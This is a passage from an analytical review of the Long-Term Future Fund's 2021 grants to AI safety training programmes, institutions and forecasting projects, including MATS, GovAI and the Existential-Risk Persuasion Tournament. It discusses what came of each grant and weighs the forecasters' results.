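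Private donors kept the camp going. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) reports that by December 2024, alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and projects begun at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants. These totals cover all alumni, including those who didn't need the camp's help. They also include a job at OpenAI, a kind of position the organisers consider harmful on balance.

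The camp received 405 applications for its tenth edition, up 65%. AI Safety Camp (2025) announced an eleventh edition, online from January to April 2026, and AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects. In early 2026 the organisers were raising money for a twelfth, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations (Ellen, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*).

### Summer fellowships

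The largest itemised grant of the year, $305,000, went to a new summer fellowship, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). It paired people from fields outside AI with safety researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. The mentors chose the projects, which might, for example, apply ideas about evolution to AI safety. Hubinger explained in the December report by Bergal and colleagues that he backed it mainly because so many good mentors wanted to take part.

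Hubinger's main doubt was whether the fellows would stay in AI safety afterwards. The fellowship deliberately chose people with little background in AI safety or effective altruism, and they had careers in their own fields to go back to. He thought AI safety needed such people badly enough to try, and he also saw the grant as a way to find out how many would stay.

The programme still runs, now under the name Principles of Intelligence. Its *Connecting scientists* describes a three-month fellowship for about 20 people a year. The programme has also added grants of $6,000 to $10,000 a month for established researchers, lasting six to twelve months, and a six-week residency in London for mathematicians and physicists. Fellows who want to stay in the field after the summer therefore have somewhere to apply. Hubinger's question was about the fellows, however, so the programme's survival doesn't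 settle it.

A smaller grant supported the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva received $34,064 for a six-week programme in which up to ten students at Swiss universities would research global catastrophic risks. Gooen, who evaluated the grant, had noticed that Geneva's effective altruists had introduced a surprising number of good researchers to longtermism, though most of those researchers then left for jobs elsewhere. He trusted the group to run an event but was unsure how strong the students would be, because the best Swiss students might instead choose similar programmes that accepted applicants from all over the world.

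Within months, other summer programmes had filled up and were sending students to CHERI, probably in part because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had cancelled its own summer programme that year. CHERI told four of these students that they could come but that it might not be able to pay them, and the fund gave another $11,094 to cover their stipends, work hours and retreat costs. Bergal still didn't know how good the programme was, but she argued in her July report with colleagues that some students would benefit just from having a structured place to do research, and that paying only part of the group could create an unhealthy atmosphere. The referrals eased Gooen's worry about numbers but didn't show whether CHERI could attract the strongest students, because the referred students came from programmes that had no room for them.

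### Stanford and the origins of MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) was a new group with 12 undergraduate affiliates. It ran a research fellowship, an annual conference and a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The LTFF gave it $60,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that pays for things universities often won't, such as part-time help with small practical tasks. Gooen thought money given through BERI was a bit more effective than an ordinary donation to the group.

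Open Philanthropy already supported SERI, but both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted the group to have more than one funder. Gooen saw that if the LTFF simply copied Open Philanthropy's decisions, both funders would be relying on the same judgment. So he made his own enquiries, asking several people close to the Stanford group what they thought of it. Their reviews were glowing, although their ties to the group meant they weren't neutral.

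Gooen was more wary of giving small amounts to large organisations. A funder who pays for a small part of a project still has to understand all of it. By his estimates of evaluation time, a $20,000 grant moves $2,000 for every hour a manager spends if the whole project costs $20,000, but about $330 if it costs $4 million. A funder could save time by trusting someone else's evaluation, but then it would no longer be adding a second opinion. Small grants also give the funder little influence. If an organisation has a few projects the LTFF would love to fund but spends most of its budget on others, a small grant may be worth making for those few alone, but it's too small to persuade the organisation to do more of them.

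The fund granted $15,000 to the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which teaches gifted high-school students. Open Philanthropy was SPARC's main funder. Habryka thought SPARC had an excellent record of interesting such students in the long-term future, including several gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also had a vague sense that parts of the programme had got worse since most of its founders had left. He didn't look into it, because the grant was too small to justify the time.

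SERI later created MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which became one of the field's main training programmes. Its link to the LTFF's 2021 grant is weak. The trial programme began in the autumn of 2021, months after the grant, and Hubinger did all the mentoring, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the trial. The LTFF's $60,000 may have helped keep SERI going, but the purposes Gooen listed for the grant didn't include MATS.

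The LTFF's main contribution came in June 2022, when it gave MATS a separate grant of $316,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The money was for the second cohort, according to *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, a note from the ARM Fund, a later fund with some of the same managers. Open Philanthropy gave that cohort $1,008,127 (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*), so the LTFF supplied about a quarter of their combined funding. The mentors included Hubinger and John Wentworth (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, 2022). Bergal was presumably referring to this grant when she listed SERI MATS among the fund's "great" grants in 2023.

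MATS is now an independent nonprofit and began moving to three cohorts a year in 2026. It counts more than 450 researchers so far and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which reports an earlier survey, found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. However, only 46% of alumni responded, and those who had left the field were probably less likely to reply.

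Those rates are far higher than the 5 to 10% for AI Safety Camp, but the figures measure different things. Arb tried to count people who wouldn't have joined the field without the camp, while MATS counts everyone who is in it now. In a reply to Arb, MATS described its purpose as speeding up researchers more than bringing new people into the field. It accepted about 15% of applicants and turned away some who already had experience in AI safety research. Many of its scholars would have ended up in the field anyway, though perhaps later or with worse training. The programme may still have made a big difference to some of them. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, as crediting the programme with the company's existence.

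### Two new institutions

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It was part of the University of Oxford until its head, Allan Dafoe, took a senior job at DeepMind and could no longer run it there. Its organisers planned to turn it into an independent nonprofit and asked for $257,000 to cover legal costs, the first two hires and three months of Markus Anderljung's time to set it up. Another funder covered $80,000, and the LTFF paid the remaining $177,000.

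Bergal liked several of GovAI's reports, but guessed that it had done most good by training people who went on to useful work at GovAI and elsewhere. That made leaving Oxford risky, because the university's name had helped GovAI attract people who might not have joined an ordinary nonprofit. She hoped GovAI's reputation would carry over, especially since some AI governance researchers were staying at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That connection lasted less than three years, because the institute closed in April 2024. By then GovAI had its own legal home, so the grant's timing looks good in hindsight. Gooen's objection also hardly applied to this grant, because the LTFF paid more than two thirds of the start-up budget.

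The Legal Priorities Project received $135,000 to hire two researchers and someone to run its operations. It wanted to produce academic legal research on protecting the long-term future, which could influence policymakers. But Daniel Eth, the guest manager who evaluated the grant, thought governments seldom adopt a policy because of a principled academic argument, even if they cite one afterwards.

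He supported the grant anyway. The project's research agenda was good, and he thought its staff's degrees from places like Harvard would matter more than usual, since lawyers and officials pay attention to credentials. If the project failed, the fund would have lost some money but learned something about a kind of work that had rarely been tried. This argument is better for a first grant than for later ones, because a funder eventually has to decide what would count as failure. One of the new researchers planned to study research that could be misused to make biological weapons, and the other planned to study how constitutions might protect future generations. The organisation has since become the Institute for Law & AI, whose subject is narrower than either researcher's was in 2021.

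### A podcast, a course and advice for newcomers

The AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), in which Daniel Filan interviews alignment researchers about their work, was one of the cheapest of these projects and, in hindsight, one of Bergal's favourites. Filan received $5,280 for editing, transcripts and recording space. Each episode had 200 to 400 downloads in early 2021. By one guide's estimate, this put the podcast in the top 10 to 25%, though Bergal thought this a dubious measure. The download figures, along with reports from people who had found it useful, were enough to convince her of its value. She also thought that researchers speaking informally often reveal why they chose a problem and how confident they are in their results, which their papers tend to leave out.

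The fund later gave Filan $23,544 for 12 more episodes, or just under $2,000 each, which this time included pay for his own work. A podcast with a few hundred listeners can be useful if they include the people who decide what to work on or fund, and the report on that grant contains a small piece of evidence that AXRP was useful. Habryka had found nobody who could explain Vanessa Kosoy's highly technical alignment research to him in simple terms, but he had heard that her AXRP interview was a better introduction than anything before it.

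Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, received $71,500 to improve a free online course on the economics of transformative AI. The course started with familiar topics such as automation and growth, then covered the possibility of explosive growth and the problem of controlling AI. Bergal hoped it would reach economics students who would care about the long-term future once they heard the arguments. Economists had already greatly influenced longtermist thinking, so even one or two good recruits might justify the cost.

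Korinek wanted 50 students to finish the first run, at a cost of $1,430 each. Bergal thought 50 was probably too few to find anyone who would become really excited about the subject. Her case for the grant depended on the course running several times, which would spread the cost of the videos over more students. She also thought the material was the best collection on the subject she knew of, so it could be useful to people who never took the course.

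The fund also made smaller grants for similar outreach. Nicholas Whitaker, an editor of the magazine *Works in Progress*, received $18,000 to build links with people who study the causes of progress. The philosopher William D'Alessandro received $22,570 for speakers and events around a master's course on longtermism. EA Sweden received $4,562 for a Nordic conference where newcomers could meet senior researchers. A couple of anonymous applicants who were learning to run projects for the alignment community received $44,552. The fund made this grant largely on the recommendation of another EA fund.

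JJ Hepburn gave one-to-one advice to people trying to get into AI safety, through AI Safety Support, an organisation that had grown out of conversations at AI Safety Camp. In July 2021 its future was unclear, and Hepburn expected that he would need an ordinary job if he got no funding. The LTFF paid him $25,000 for six months to keep advising people and work out what to do next. Hubinger had no firm view on what he should do next, but thought he would also be good at operations work. In November 2022 AI Safety Support received $1,538,000 to support the third cohort of MATS, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022).

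## Grants to forecasting and AI strategy projects and what came of them

The LTFF spent most of its money because it believed advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but nobody had a well-tested estimate of how likely that was. The largest of its eight grants for forecasting and AI strategy paid for an attempt to produce better estimates, and made up over a third of the money in this category.

The LTFF paid $200,000 towards a $572,000 tournament in which "superforecasters" and subject experts would compete at estimating existential risks, such as human extinction. Another donor paid the rest. The idea came from Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist. Tetlock was known for his work on superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly about events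 in the next year or two.

Bergal, who evaluated the grant, guessed that the best existing estimates were those in *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. She wanted figures that outsiders would find more credible, and thought Tetlock's reputation would help. The three applicants knew much more about forecasting than about existential risk, so she asked Max Daniel to check in with them regularly and introduce them to people who worked on it.

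### The proposed design

Under the original plan, described in the July report by Bergal and colleagues, a panel of experts would choose 10 long-run questions about existential risk and 20 short-run questions whose answers might give early warning of those risks. The experts would answer all 30 and explain their reasoning. Two groups of superforecasters would then do the same.

The organisers would then hold a persuasion contest, splitting the experts in two and joining each half to a group of superforecasters. Each combined team would write the best case for the superforecasters' median answers, and would earn more money the further the other team's experts moved towards them. The organisers would pay only for moving experts towards the superforecasters, which presupposed that the superforecasters were closer to the truth.

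Finally, a representative national sample would make its own forecasts. Half of these people would then see the superforecasters' numbers, and the other half would see the numbers with the explanations. Everyone would forecast again, and the difference in accuracy between the two halves would measure how much good explanations help. After one to three years, the organisers would also check whether the tournament had made its participants more accurate on the short-run questions.

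### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can score a short-run forecast against what happens, but with extinction by 2100 they would have to wait decades to reward anyone, and forecasters would get no feedback to learn from. The plan for these questions was to use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for coming close to the median forecast of another group.

Suppose five people in group B put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 3%. In group A, Dana says 4% and Eli says 10%. If the penalty is the square of the distance from group B's median, Dana loses 1 point and Eli loses 49. The organisers can calculate these penalties the same day.

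Dana can't see group B's answers, but she knows its members have good track records and are trying to predict her group's answers too. In theory, her best strategy is to study the question carefully, because she expects them to do the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) concede in *Reciprocal Scoring* that a participant could also win without studying the question, by writing 0 if everyone else writes 0. In their simple model, this stops working once people know that at least one participant will do the work anyway and believe that careful people will reach the same answer.

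Someone might also leave out a useful fact because the other group probably hasn't heard of it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and Monrad's team tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the actual outcome, and another, the reciprocal scoring group, for being close to a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes went to random winners. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring was therefore about as good as ordinary scoring, though it did slightly worse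 on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

This is good evidence for questions with answers a month away, but much weaker evidence for questions about extinction. That's because the superforecasters on that panel were competing to predict what would really happen, whereas on a question about 2100, both groups can only try to match each other's forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring also doesn't measure whether a consensus is right. If the true risk in the example were 10%, Eli would be correct and still lose. If he expected group B to say 3%, he would score better by writing 3% than by writing what he believed. The tournament partly addressed this by asking people separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what others would say. But *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) still advised treating such scores "warily,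 as imperfect proxies for objective metrics".

### What the participants predicted

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It had 59 questions, up from the 30 planned. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again.

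*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives the main results. Karger is FRI's research director. In the table, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the experts in the last row are AI specialists.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
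| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two sides disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimates suggest bias, but the difference between the short-run and long-run forecasts may not, since someone can consistently expect little trouble in the next three years and a great deal in the next fifty.

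The format probably didn't help either. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads.

The experts were also unusual. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. The 6% and 3% in the table therefore come from experts who were willing to spend months on this, and experts in general might well give lower figures.

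People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would favour the sceptics if reciprocal scores, which measure that skill, also indicate accuracy over long periods, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so familiarity could explain their advantage.

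Bergal had hoped the tournament would produce more credible numbers, and in one sense it did. She later praised it, and its results appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong. But the tournament produced two credible estimates of the risk from AI, and they differ by a factor of eight.

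### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The short-run questions were supposed to help with this disagreement by showing whose judgement was better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting the parts of each question separately) had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress:

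| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same pattern appeared in a separate experiment on AI benchmarks that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported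 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

The experts' better record on AI is a reason to trust them more about how fast it will develop. It's a weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk, because many participants who gave low estimates argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard, however capable AI became. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. This rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply, would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the estimate from the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. So most of the gap between the two groups' estimates would remain even if they agreed that AGI was coming.

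Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

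The short-run questions also did not settle whom to believe about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, so they may not have tested much of the judgement needed to estimate extinction risk. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

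### Finding out why people disagree

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

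In spring 2021, the LTFF gave $80,000 to David Manheim's team, which had a similar aim. The team wanted to map the uncertainties behind AI risk and how they depend on each other, ask safety experts about them, and publish the result as an interactive model. Readers could see which assumptions led to a high estimate. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins had supported the project's first year but declined to pay for a second. Eth was co-leading the project, so he stayed out of the decision, as did Gooen.

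Habryka found the plan high-level and vague, and was especially hesitant because it came from a large team. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May report, he guessed that the grant would mainly give some promising researchers time to think about AI risk with few constraints. He trusted Manheim, whom the fund had supported before, partly because Manheim published his thinking and discussed it openly. This extends the "tenure" argument to a whole team, including some people Habryka didn't know. Manheim received another $70,000 later in the year, this time for work on biological risk and policy and for setting up an organisation in Israel.

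Noemi Dreksler received $99,551 for two years of surveys on AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The surveys were to cover economists, AI researchers and the public in several countries. Bergal was most interested in the surveys of economists. She also liked the idea of one person specialising in such surveys, because that person might become fast enough that others could cheaply order data when they had a decision to make.

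A survey reaches far more people than a tournament, but respondents spend much less time on their answers, which can depend heavily on the wording. In an extreme case, when FRI asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% for those answering in percentages and about one in 15 million for those answering in odds. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested by how much. That alone could make it worth having a specialist who knows about such effects.

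### Faster feedback for forecasters

Joel Becker, a first-year doctoral student in economics at New York University, received $42,000 to replace three years of teaching income. One of his plans was to test long-range forecasting in simulated settings. For example, people could forecast real historical events without knowing which events they were, so a researcher could check a "fifty-year" forecast immediately.

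Gooen thought Becker asked better questions than most academics in the area and used more modern software. But he found much of the academic research on forecasting unrealistic, and thought theoretical foundations and advanced software would be more valuable. He valued the grant mainly for what Becker might later do with the skills and credentials. The managers had no fixed view on paying to free researchers from teaching, since Hubinger refused to do so for David Reber a few months later.

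Logan McNichols tried something similar on a much smaller scale, with $3,200 to pay people to test a training programme. Testers would practise on questions that already had answers, so they could learn immediately how well they had done. Because anyone who looks up background information may stumble on the answer, McNichols had people work in pairs, with one gathering information and the other making the forecast. Habryka explained in the December report by Bergal and colleagues that he thought the idea reasonable and didn't examine such a small grant closely.

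### Researchers working on their own

Tegan McCaslin received $80,401, her third grant from the fund for independent research. She had used the earlier grants to write a report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and a draft comparing how efficiently biological evolution and deep learning improve cognitive abilities. In the draft, she also asked whether the same tasks are hard for both. If so, the history of evolution might help predict which abilities AI will acquire next.

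Eth liked these questions because academics would probably find them too speculative and few people in effective altruism were studying them. Both projects relied on very few data points, which weakened them. He suspected that more data existed and was worth searching for.

Eth was less sure that McCaslin should keep working alone, and used the write-up to warn other independent researchers too. His biggest worry was that a researcher working alone can drift away from the problems a field cares about and produce almost nothing of value, though he saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and have no organisation to circulate their work. Eth thought McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved. She had shown drafts to some senior researchers, and he advised her to post unfinished work more widely,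 for instance on the EA Forum, to get criticism and readers.

This advice is sensible and easy to follow, though it depends on busy people choosing to read drafts. It also doesn't explain why the fund should pay for a third period of independent work if an organisation would suit the researcher better. Eth's answer was essentially that the first two periods had produced good research.

Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, received $4,800 to spend three months studying AI takeoff, or how quickly and smoothly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Ho was new to AI strategy but would work with Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Gleave thought earlier work on the subject was shallow enough that a capable newcomer could add to it.

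Rethink Priorities, an established research organisation, applied for funding to study global security, forecasting, and how to talk to the public about longtermism. Bergal judged the application much as she would have judged several independent researchers, because the topics had little to do with each other and the organisation's team for long-term questions was new. She favoured the last topic because she saw a clear need for it. The value of the other two would depend on details missing from the application. The fund paid $70,000, a quarter of the request, which she guessed was its fair share given the other funders available.

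Bergal thought the researchers were promising enough to fund for a year to see what they produced. One of them was Linchuan Zhang, who later became an LTFF manager. At the time, Bergal knew Zhang mainly for good forecasts and useful comments on the EA Forum.
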